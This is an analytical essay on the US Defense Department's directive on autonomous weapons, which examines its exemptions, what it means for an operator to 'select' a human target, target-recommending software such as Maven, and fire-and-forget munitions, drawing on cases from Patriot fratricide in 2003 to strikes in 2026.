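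The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, explained why even a rare error was dangerous in Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in the field, radars could have observed friendly aircraft potentially millions of times. If the software had misread one in a million of those observations, it would have reported several false missiles, not many fewer than the nine real ones. Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

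The board judged that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly planes. It recommended giving operators more control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly notes that the coalition quickly gained control of the air, so the mix of objects there differed from what the system's design assumed.

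The directive's exemption can cover defense against a time-critical attack by a single missile, regardless of how many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. A Patriot battery operating as in 2003 would therefore probably qualify today if it were defending an occupied base. The rule against selecting people would not have saved the three airmen, because the system selected their aircraft, which it had classified as missiles. The 2023 provision for networked defense could help, since the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked links that might have shown them it was friendly. But a connection to other radars helps only if it provides better information, and in the F/A-18 case it reinforced the mistaken classification.

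### Later shootdowns

Such mistakes still happen when humans decide whether to fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman and hit one, whose aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles, according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Earlier, the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones that the Houthis in Yemen had launched, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

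Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also cites rushed training and failed equipment. Because the captain decided to fire, the Gettysburg case is evidence against assuming that a human decision would prevent the errors of an automatic mode. It also shows that faulty equipment and the stress of a recent attack can mislead a person deciding to fire much as they mislead a person supervising an automatic mode.

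Two incidents in 2026 are weaker evidence about supervised weapons. On March 1, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defenses in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). But TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. If so, an automatic defensive system may not have been involved. According to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), an American aircraft hit an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot survived, and the investigation is still under way.

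### How far the case for fast defenses reaches

Someone could accept all this evidence and still support the exemption. The crews of attacking military vehicles are normally lawful targets, an object diving at a ship is behaving like an attacker, and people can die if the system defending them responds too slowly. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode and did not fire.

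Patriot's record in 2003 also supports this argument. The Defense Science Board found that none of the nine ballistic missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles arrived. Hawley makes many criticisms of the automatic mode but supports a high level of automation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm human operators.

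The case is strongest for missiles, rockets and drones, which have nobody inside, and for places with little other traffic. It is weaker in crowded airspace, because software infers an attack from measurements such as speed, height and direction. Those measurements made the Tornado look like an attacker when it was returning to base to land. In July 1988, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter, and the captain gave the order to fire.

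*Machine Failing* (2024) examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases together and argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to such accidents. If so, the best time to prevent them is before a weapon is built. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Senior review would let officials question a weapon's criteria for identifying targets before formal development, but exempt weapons skip this review. Ordinary testing could still catch overly broad criteria if testers include enough friendly and civilian traffic.

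In harbors, defenders have more time but may be less able to tell who is hostile. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in Aden. In July 2012, a security team on the supply ship USNS Rappahannock fired on a small boat approaching near Dubai and killed a fisherman. A speedboat traveling at 40 knots covers 500 meters in about 25 seconds, which may give an operator enough time to select it as a target. Speed is therefore a weaker reason for automatic fire against boats than against missiles, although a swarm of boats could still overwhelm the operators.

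A boat's crew can surrender by cutting the engine and raising their hands, and attacking them is then unlawful if their intention is clear. Software that fires only at approaching objects might spare the boat if it stopped, even without recognizing the surrender, but a boat with its engine off can keep drifting toward the ship. The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases helps a little, because it covers only the interception of attempted attacks, and a crew that has surrendered is no longer attempting one. The separate exemption for defending uncrewed vessels does not contain that condition.

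Aircrew have no generally accepted signal for surrender, but the law of war forbids attacking people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. To respect these protections, an operator has to see what the crew is doing and have time to stop the weapon. The directive does not require an exempt weapon to have a camera, so its operator may see a boat only as a symbol on a radar screen.

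## What it means for an operator to select a person

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, unlike the one for supervised defenses, covers attacks aimed at people if an operator has selected them. How much this condition protects anyone depends on what an operator must do to "select" a person, and the directive does not specify most of that.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon system, "once activated, is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 wording is nearly identical.

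The word "intended" means that whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on its design and planned use, regardless of what happens in a particular attack. If a missile loses track of the fighter an operator chose and kills a passerby, the missile is still semi-autonomous. The death is an "unintended engagement," which designers must make acceptably rare. The word "only" excludes a weapon that would attack the operator's choice first and then look for more people by itself. The operator must also make the choice before the attack, so merely having a chance to object does not count as selecting someone.

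The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system," so software cannot fill the role. This definition is awkward to apply to large headquarters, where one group of officers often chooses the targets and a different crew releases the weapons. A pilot who receives coordinates and drops a guided bomb on them may know almost nothing about the people there. Presumably the officers' choice counts as the operator's, since otherwise many ordinary air strikes would be in doubt, but the directive does not address this.

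The word "targets" has no qualifier. The other three exemptions in the 2023 text apply only to materiel targets, while the one for semi-autonomous weapons covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" against people or objects. The 2012 text likewise excluded humans in its paragraph on supervised defenses but not in the preceding paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons. There is thus no separate rule for selecting a person, and the same definition applies to people and objects.

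Gubrud (2012), a critic of the policy, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* six days after the original directive came out that it "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, against all targets. Gubrud summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." This slogan describes the exemptions well, but Gubrud pointed out that it does not describe what senior officials may approve.

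### What the machine may still do

The definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to perform many of the steps in an attack, so the operator's part can be the single step of selecting the target. If a drone is filming a ridge, for example, its software may search the video for human shapes, follow them as they move, label one as a man with a rifle and alert the operator by drawing a box around him. The operator then selects him. After that, the software may rank him among other people the operator has selected, choose the moment to fire and guide the munition until it hits.

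In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) list similar tasks and ask which ones make a weapon autonomous when a machine performs them. The directive uses target selection as the criterion. This is simple and keeps ordinary guided missiles out of the autonomous category, but it gives little weight to the earlier steps, which determine whom the operator sees. If the software misses a white flag, or draws its box around a farmer with a long tool, the operator starts with misleading information.

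The definition permits "prioritizing selected targets," which means ranking people after the operator has chosen them. Software that ranks people beforehand has more influence on the choice, because a busy operator will probably start at the top of the list. The directive does not rule out ranking people beforehand as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select, because its list of permitted functions is expressly incomplete.

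Letting a machine time the shot also matters more for people than for objects, because a person can surrender after being selected. With a rifle sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, a soldier marks a target and holds the trigger, and the rifle fires only when the sight calculates that the shot will hit. The delay is normally short, but the definition sets no maximum. A sentry gun could wait twenty minutes for a selected man to step out from behind a wall, and an operator who had looked away would not know if he came out with his hands up.

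### Specific target groups made up of people

An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of an individual target. The 2012 text used this term without defining it, which Scharre calls a source of considerable confusion. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new version because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

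None of the definition's examples is a group of people. The definition probably covers people too, since it refers to "potential targets" of any kind, but people are harder than ships to sort into discrete groups.

Suppose an operator watches a squad of eight enemy soldiers walk along a tree line for ten minutes, then sends small guided munitions to attack them. This fits the definition well because the group is specific, the operator can see who is in it, and its members belong to one unit, like tanks in a formation.

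An operator who selects a squad still leaves some choices to the weapon. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre works, describes existing munitions in which a carrier releases several smaller munitions over a group chosen by an operator. Each smaller munition then selects its own target within the group. If an operator sent three of them against the eight soldiers, software would determine which three to attack, and the weapon would remain exempt. This may not matter much with tanks, but one of the eight people could be a medic, whom the law of war generally protects, or a prisoner whom the others are leading away.

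A group can also change after a person selects it. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the area the brigade sent them to search. This would arguably break the link to the original human judgment, and it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible if the drones then violated the law of war.

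The same problem is worse for a squad. Soldiers scatter within seconds of hearing a drone, and they are much harder to tell apart from other people than tanks are from other vehicles. If two of the eight run into a village and the munition follows them without losing them, it is still attacking people the operator selected. If it loses them and searches the village for someone similar, it is probably making a new selection. The directive also has no rule for people who join the group later, though the most natural reading is that the operator selected only the eight people on the screen.

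If an operator selects a building and a missile destroys it, the target is an object, and the presence of people inside raises the ordinary questions about lawful targets and civilian harm. The definition matters when the operator instead sends small armed drones through the windows to attack each person they find.

The walls tell an operator where the occupants are, but not whether they belong together or whether any of them is a fighter. An operator who has never seen the occupants may not know whether there are two or twenty. One could still argue that they are a discrete group, since the walls separate them from everyone else. If the operator watched six fighters enter an empty house and kept every door in view, the case is close to that of the squad. But if the operator knows only that a radio signal came from the house, it is hard to see how they have selected any person. The directive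 does not specify how much an operator must know about a group's members, so it does not settle the cases in between.

A narrower answer may follow from the law of war. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object chosen for attack, and continues until someone or something has identified that target. On this view, an operator who had not seen the occupants could not have finished verifying them when the drones took off.

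A selection of all armed men in a valley is almost certainly too broad. "Armed men" is a general class, and Tan reads the repeated word "particular" in the definition's examples as a sign that "any hostile soldier" would not be specific enough for a semi-autonomous weapon.

Limiting the weapon to the valley does not turn a class of people into a specific group. If it did, the Harpy would be semi-autonomous, because it searches a limited region for a type of radar. The 2023 text also requires every weapon to finish its engagements within the area its commander intends, so practically any autonomous weapon could avoid being classed as autonomous. The men there would qualify as a specific group only if the operator had observed those particular men and the weapon could keep to them. The distinction also matters in practice because, in rural Afghanistan for example, many men who were not fighters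 owned rifles.

Something close to the valley case has already happened in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, whom AI had identified as targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The directive does not bind Ukraine. If the American military bought a weapon for this use and its operators chose only the area, it would be an autonomous weapon that selects people and would need senior review.

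### "Determination" or "identification"

The 2023 version changed the 2012 definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target or group of targets "is to be engaged" to the "identification" of a target or group of targets "for engagement." Scharre's commentary covers only the most significant changes and does not discuss this one. Human Rights Watch criticized the new version's changes to definitions and terms more generally, calling some of them problematic.

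The difference could matter because determining that someone is to be attacked is a decision, while identifying someone may only mean recognizing them. Suppose software shows an operator a figure and prompts them to say whether it is an enemy fighter. The operator answers yes, and the weapon fires. Under the 2012 wording, the operator has not clearly selected the person, because nobody asked the operator whether to attack. Under the 2023 wording, one could argue that the operator identified the person and therefore selected them.

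The new wording could also have the opposite effect. A semi-autonomous weapon may perform tasks that include "identifying potential targets." If identification amounts to selection, a machine that performs this permitted task might be selecting targets. Many weapons that have always been semi-autonomous would then start to look autonomous, which the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted.

On a more relaxed reading, the change has no effect. The words "for engagement" imply that someone has decided to attack, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires operator control over "the decision to select." Recognizing a potential target is then different from identifying a target for engagement. Scharre also writes that the substance of the semi-autonomous definition did not change. This reading is probably right, since it makes the glossary consistent and nobody involved has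 suggested that the drafters meant to lower the standard.

Still, the old word, "determination", was better, and the Pentagon could restore it without any drawback. Sari notes that the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, with identifying and selecting as separate functions. Sari adds that selecting ordinarily means choosing among alternatives by some criteria. The 2023 definition blurs the distinction between identifying and selecting at the point where the machine's work ends and the operator's is supposed to begin.

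### What the operator does not have to do

The selection rule sets no minimum for what an operator must know about a person before selecting them. The operator might clearly see a man firing a machine gun, or might have only a gray shape on a thermal camera or the location of a phone. The 2023 text does require controls that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions," but the details concern the machine rather than the person being selected: which actions it will perform, what state it is in and how to switch its functions on and off.

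The rule also sets no minimum time for selecting a person. An operator who has to work through 80 candidates in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each, and the definition does not distinguish a choice made in 45 seconds from one made in two seconds.

The directive allows machines to suggest targets, since its list of permitted functions includes "cuing potential targets to operators." It does not say how carefully an operator must check a suggestion before accepting it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds it easier to imagine algorithms that accurately target ships or planes than ones trained to attack individual people, and harder still to imagine a machine judging by itself whether someone is a combatant. Yet a semi-autonomous weapon may present its operator with exactly that judgment. If the operator has no other information and always agrees, the machine is in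 practice choosing the targets, even though the operator formally selects them. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed how easily this can happen under pressure.

The operator also has no duty under the selection rule to look again before the weapon fires, even though the target may have surrendered in the meantime. The directive demands an off switch for a supervised gun that shoots at missiles, but does not demand one as a condition of exempting a missile that an operator has aimed at a person. (Some weapons keep searching after launch or lose contact with their operators, which makes a second look harder still.)

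### Whether other rules fill the gaps

Defenders of the directive can answer that other rules already impose these duties. People who authorize, direct or operate a semi-autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders about when troops may use force). The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the human judgment the directive requires as broad involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Horowitz takes appropriate judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, with a person who remains accountable for it.

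According to Sari, when an operator sends a weapon against a preselected target, the law requires the operator to verify before launch that the target is a military objective. Sari breaks the general duty of verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. The duty appears in Additional Protocol I, but Sari notes that it is also customary law, so it does not depend on American ratification. The ban on attacking people who are hors de combat covers much of what this duty does not, since an operator who sees a selected man surrender must stop the attack if they can.

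Rules of engagement can be stricter and more specific. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops generally needed "positive identification," meaning reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate, before they fired. Commanders can adapt such orders to a particular city or week much faster than the Pentagon can amend a directive. A fixed minimum time for looking at a target, which no Pentagon directive sets for riflemen either, would be a strange rule because ten seconds may be plenty to judge a man who is shooting but far too little to judge one digging by a road.

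Unlike a rifle, a semi-autonomous weapon can suggest whom to shoot. The law requires operators to do what is feasible, and the weapon's design partly determines what is feasible. If the screen shows only a symbol and the software allows five seconds to respond, the operator can hardly check for a white flag, and a court or commander might reasonably conclude that the operator did everything possible. Training cannot fully solve this, because even a trained operator needs enough information to judge the target. The directive governs design, so it is the natural place to require that weapons for use against people give operators enough information to make a real choice. Its general requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" supports this, and legal reviewers could insist on such features, but no clause in the selection rule requires them to.

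Rules of engagement also vary between operations, and the military keeps many of them secret. The public can read the directive but usually cannot find out how much certainty a given operator needed before selecting a person.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." This exclusion probably covers many of the decision-support systems that now help armies choose targets, which analyze information and make recommendations but do not apply force themselves.

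Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on this policy at the Pentagon, divide military action into three stages in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. First, leaders decide to begin an operation. During the operation, staffs work out what to attack, sometimes with software that recommends targets. Operators then use weapons against the targets they receive. Horowitz and Kahn write that the recommending software is not a weapon system, because humans decide whether to accept its suggestions and pass them on. Sari also distinguishes informing a decision to use force from engaging a target.

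The line between a weapon system and the software that supports it is not entirely firm. In their 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz wrote that a weapon system includes the munition, the launching platform, the sensor, the "targeting process" and anything else needed for an engagement. A broad reading could include the software that picks the target. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system," which covers weapons together with the related equipment and personnel required for self-sufficiency. A general planning tool that serves hundreds of different weapons is probably not required for any one of them, so Horowitz and Kahn are likely right about most current software. A program built into one drone to pick out people for its operator is much more clearly part of a weapon. Tan expects the distinction to become harder to maintain as weapons become parts of a larger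 network, with much of the autonomy located outside any individual weapon.

The exclusion and the selection rule together leave a gap in senior review. Suppose a program on a headquarters server searches video and phone records, lists suspected fighters and recommends a strike on each. An officer approves the names, and a drone crew attacks them with guided missiles. The missiles are semi-autonomous because people selected the targets, and the program is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. Neither needs senior review, even if the officer approved every name within seconds. A system on board the drone that did the same sorting and fired without the officer would need senior approval twice.

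The difference is justified if the officer actually examines each name. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. ARI considers the spread of modern AI into more military uses a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

### Maven and the Minab strike

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which helps staffs combine intelligence and find targets. Horowitz and Kahn note that US Central Command used it in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that the department used "a lot" of AI decision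 support to plan strikes in that war. He points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, which shows why the time each approval takes has become a serious question. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

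One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The campaign is known to have used Maven, but the cause of the strike has not been established. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. It is therefore unclear whether any software recommended the school as a target.

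If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, the planners probably thought they were attacking a military building, and nobody selected the children as targets. The directive's selection rule would have done little to prevent this. A guided missile aimed at a building an officer has approved is semi-autonomous even if the officer relied on an old photograph.

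## Weapons that search after launch or lose contact

An operator can select a target before the weapon has detected it. Many missiles switch on their seeker, the sensor that finds and follows a target, only when they are far from the launcher, and often nobody then checks that the seeker has found the intended target. The directive still treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if their users follow certain procedures, which exempts them from senior review even when the targets are people.

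### Fire and forget

A fire-and-forget munition needs no guidance from its operator after launch. A Javelin's seeker locks on while the missile is still on the soldier's shoulder, so the soldier can see what it has locked onto. A lock-on-after-launch munition flies to where the operator expects the target to be and then searches for it. The operator can therefore attack from behind a hill or from beyond the seeker's range, but the munition will home in on whatever it finds there that matches its criteria.

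The Department of Defense counts these munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on "tactics, techniques, and procedures" (the military's standard ways of doing a job) to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the area where the seeker can detect and lock onto something when it switches on. The 2012 text has almost the same clause.

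Suppose a missile flies 200 nautical miles toward a warship at 500 knots. During the 24-minute flight, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 12 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 450 square nautical miles. The launching crew can reduce the uncertainty by estimating the ship's course, getting a fresh position from an aircraft or setting the seeker to search only a narrow strip. They can also hold fire if a ferry is nearby. If a crew skipped these steps, an identical missile might hit the ferry.

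The safeguard is therefore a procedure that offers only a probability, and the directive sets no minimum for it. On a literal reading, a crew that raises the chance of finding only the selected ship from 30 to 40 percent has "maximized" it if nobody could do better. Officials would presumably reject such a weapon, because designers must also reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels," but the directive gives no number for those levels either.

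The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so the same missile can meet both definitions. A lock-on-after-launch missile can attack a ship that nobody chose, but it counts as semi-autonomous because the military plans to launch it only at ships that somebody has chosen. Commanders must use each weapon according to its procedures and approved category. A crew that fired the missile into an area without first choosing a target would break the directive, even though the missile would work the same way.

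One practical reason to classify weapons by purpose is that a test based on ability would make many old weapons autonomous. In an exchange that Gubrud (2015) recounts, Scharre and Horowitz gave the example of the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If such weapons were autonomous, they argued, the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing." Gubrud replied that the fuss was about future weapons. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, and wrote that if such a weapon does what its users intended, that only means it has not malfunctioned yet. For the older weapons that meet this definition, Gubrud would list exceptions in a treaty.

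Gubrud's definition is easier to apply, because an engineer can test what a weapon does but not what a military intends. But it puts a missile fired at one known ship in the same category as the Harpy, whose operators never choose a particular radar.

### Five people where there were three

Suppose a reconnaissance drone shows an operator three men firing a mortar from an orchard. The operator selects them and launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives. It arrives four minutes later, when there are five people around the mortar. A person can walk more than 300 meters in four minutes, so the newcomers might be ammunition carriers or farmers from the next field. Some of the original three may also have left.

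If the operator has a working video link, the munition is clearly semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target seconds before the attack. The operator looks at the five people, works out which ones were firing the mortar and taps one of them on the screen, and the munition dives. The operator could also select a newcomer at that point who was a lawful target.

If the operator has lost the link, the munition's instructions matter more. If the reconnaissance drone kept all three men in view and sent their positions directly to the munition, the munition would be semi-autonomous, because it would be following people the operator chose. But if its instructions are to attack any armed person within 300 meters of the mortar, it is autonomous, because "armed person" is a general class and the software would pick the individuals. It would then need senior review regardless of what the operator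 had seen four minutes earlier.

In a harder version, the munition flies to the mortar's coordinates, switches on a seeker that recognizes human shapes and attacks the first one it finds within 20 meters. The seeker cannot distinguish the mortar team from the newcomers, so the classification depends on the fire-and-forget clause. If the surrounding fields were empty and the team seemed likely to stay and keep firing, the operator had good reason to expect that the seeker would find only those three. The munition is then probably semi-autonomous, even though two other people arrived. If the orchard is beside a busy road, or mortar teams in this war usually move after a few rounds, the operator had no such reason, and the munition is in effect selecting a person by itself.

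The clause does not specify how long the flight may last or how crowded the area may be. A four-minute flight is probably too long in most inhabited places unless someone keeps watching.

The directive has no rule for the two newcomers. They are probably not part of the group the operator selected, and the same is true of people who join a squad late. A mistaken attack on one of the newcomers would be an unintended engagement, but that alone would not make the munition autonomous.

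The munition might instead dive at one of the three and kill a newcomer standing beside him. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people whom operators did not intend to target, which seems to cover this death. The 2023 text refers to force "against" such people. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording covers only attacks on the wrong target and leaves out other unintended harm. A Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both definitions include collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so the disagreement is mostly about deaths that are lawful but unintended.

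A weapon must break off or get more operator input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area. The 2023 text extends this rule to other "operational constraints," so it may protect the newcomers better. If the operator intended to attack three isolated men, the arrival of two more people arguably breaks such a constraint. A munition that could count people could turn away and circle until someone checked the target again. But the directive does not require munitions to count people, and an operator who never specified a number may not have set a constraint.

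The operator could avoid some of these problems by selecting the mortar itself, which a seeker can recognize and which remains the same target whoever is standing around it. The presence of five people would still matter under the law of war, but it would not change the munition's category.

### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The best-known dispute about a weapon that searches after launch concerns the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), made by Lockheed Martin. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it with the Navy's research office, and a B-1 bomber launched the first prototype in August 2013. The missile is meant to hit a particular enemy warship at long range without constant help from satellites or aircraft.

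Gubrud describes a Lockheed Martin video in which the missile avoids an unexpected threat, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a DARPA robotics event near Miami whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, a classification that would have implied senior review. They did not answer, but John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

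The two sides mostly disagree about how much the human choice still matters once the missile starts searching. Gubrud argues that the missile has to make a decision. It compares its sensor readings with stored data, calculates how well they match and attacks if the score is high enough. The threshold can't be complete certainty, because then the missile would never attack. Scharre and Horowitz wanted to reserve the word "decision" for people, and suggested describing semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged." Gubrud thought this clarified very little, since even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might qualify if a human had chosen its victim.

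The Pentagon's classification fits the directive as long as crews launch the missile at particular ships or groups of ships, because the definition allows a seeker to find a selected target later. Gubrud's objection is to the definition itself. But the public cannot check how much a crew must know about a ship before firing. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the Navy command responsible for the missile, says that "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" will let the missile find specific targets from "less-precise target cueing data." Less precise data leave more for the missile to determine by itself. A crew that supplied only an area and a type of ship would be using it much as others use the Harpy.

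Newer versions will rely more on software. Keller reports in *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* that AI should help the LRASM C-3 identify targets and plan its routes. It will also have data links to satellites, drones and aircraft, which might let someone confirm the target during the flight unless the enemy jams the links.

Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that looks for its target with computer vision and that nobody can override after launch. He compares it with the AIM-120, an existing radar-guided missile, and argues that an accountable human has authorized the use of force in both cases and that the new missile just has a smarter seeker. The comparison is reasonable for aircraft and ships but weaker for people, because even when a human chose the target, a seeker is much less likely to find the same person again than the same aircraft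 or ship.

### How current American munitions are classified

The Pentagon has not published a list of which category each weapon belongs to. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with senior review. Outsiders therefore have to infer each weapon's category from what manufacturers and the military reveal about how it works.

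AeroVironment's (2025) datasheet for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, a loitering munition with an anti-armor warhead, lists a tablet with "Tap-to-Target" guidance. If an operator has to tap each target before an attack, the weapon is clearly semi-autonomous.

Other descriptions are more ambiguous. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* page advertises "aided target recognition" that lets the munition "detect, classify, and engage" targets. An announcement in Seapower (2025) describes a new Switchblade as offering "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats." Taken literally, that would describe an autonomous weapon. But a company representative quoted in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) said that automatic target recognition was meant to reduce the operator's workload. Defense-Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades* likewise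 describes it as sharpening target cues "with the operator in the loop."

A weapon that can recognize targets is not necessarily autonomous. Janes reports that the Switchblade 400's processor will support both automatic and aided target recognition. Neither term specifies who orders the attack. On this evidence, the current Switchblades are most likely semi-autonomous as the American military uses them.

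The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the defense company Anduril, are harder to classify. Tan writes that they can recognize and track targets, coordinate as a swarm and carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop," which corresponds to the directive's operator-supervised category. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius identifies a potential target, the operator must decide whether to attack. Tan concludes that the Altius could be autonomous but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous weapon, through a combination of its design and operating procedures.

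The 2023 text's condition about modes "intended" to be autonomous is hard to apply to such a weapon. Suppose the Army buys a drone that has an autonomous mode but plans never to use that mode. A program office could argue that nobody intends the drone to operate autonomously, while a skeptic could reply that the manufacturer built the mode for that purpose. The directive does not specify whose intention counts. One question in its flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous system, which suggests that the military's plans matter most. If so, a drone that can hunt people by itself could avoid senior review because of a software setting and written procedures.

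### The 2012 rule on lost communications

A drone that loses contact with its operator could fly home, finish attacking a target the operator has already selected, or start looking for new ones. Jamming has made this choice more pressing. Horowitz cites its effect on remotely piloted weapons in Ukraine as a reason for more autonomy, and notes that the American military is preparing for the possibility of fighting without reliable communications in the Indo-Pacific.

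Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they did not "autonomously select and engage" targets that no authorized operator had previously selected. Designers could still let a drone finish an attack its operator had begun.

Tan describes two foreign cases that show the difference. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. American drones that only completed attacks on those targets would have complied with the 2012 rule. In the second case, a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to their operators.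 Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which their manufacturer, STM, disputes. The 2012 rule was meant to prevent a semi-autonomous American drone from choosing new human targets after losing its link.

The rule did not cover weapons on crewed aircraft, and it is unclear whether a loitering munition counted as an "unmanned platform" or only as a munition. The rule was probably not an absolute ban, because it was part of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials could presumably still approve a weapon that did not comply with it.

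### What changed when the sentence disappeared

The 2023 text omits the sentence without explanation. In its comparison of the two texts, Human Rights Watch criticized the removal of several references to "control" but did not mention this deletion.

The revision seems to have removed a protection. The old sentence gave engineers a specific requirement that testers could check by cutting a drone's link and watching what it did. The 2023 text has no equivalent, only the general duty to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

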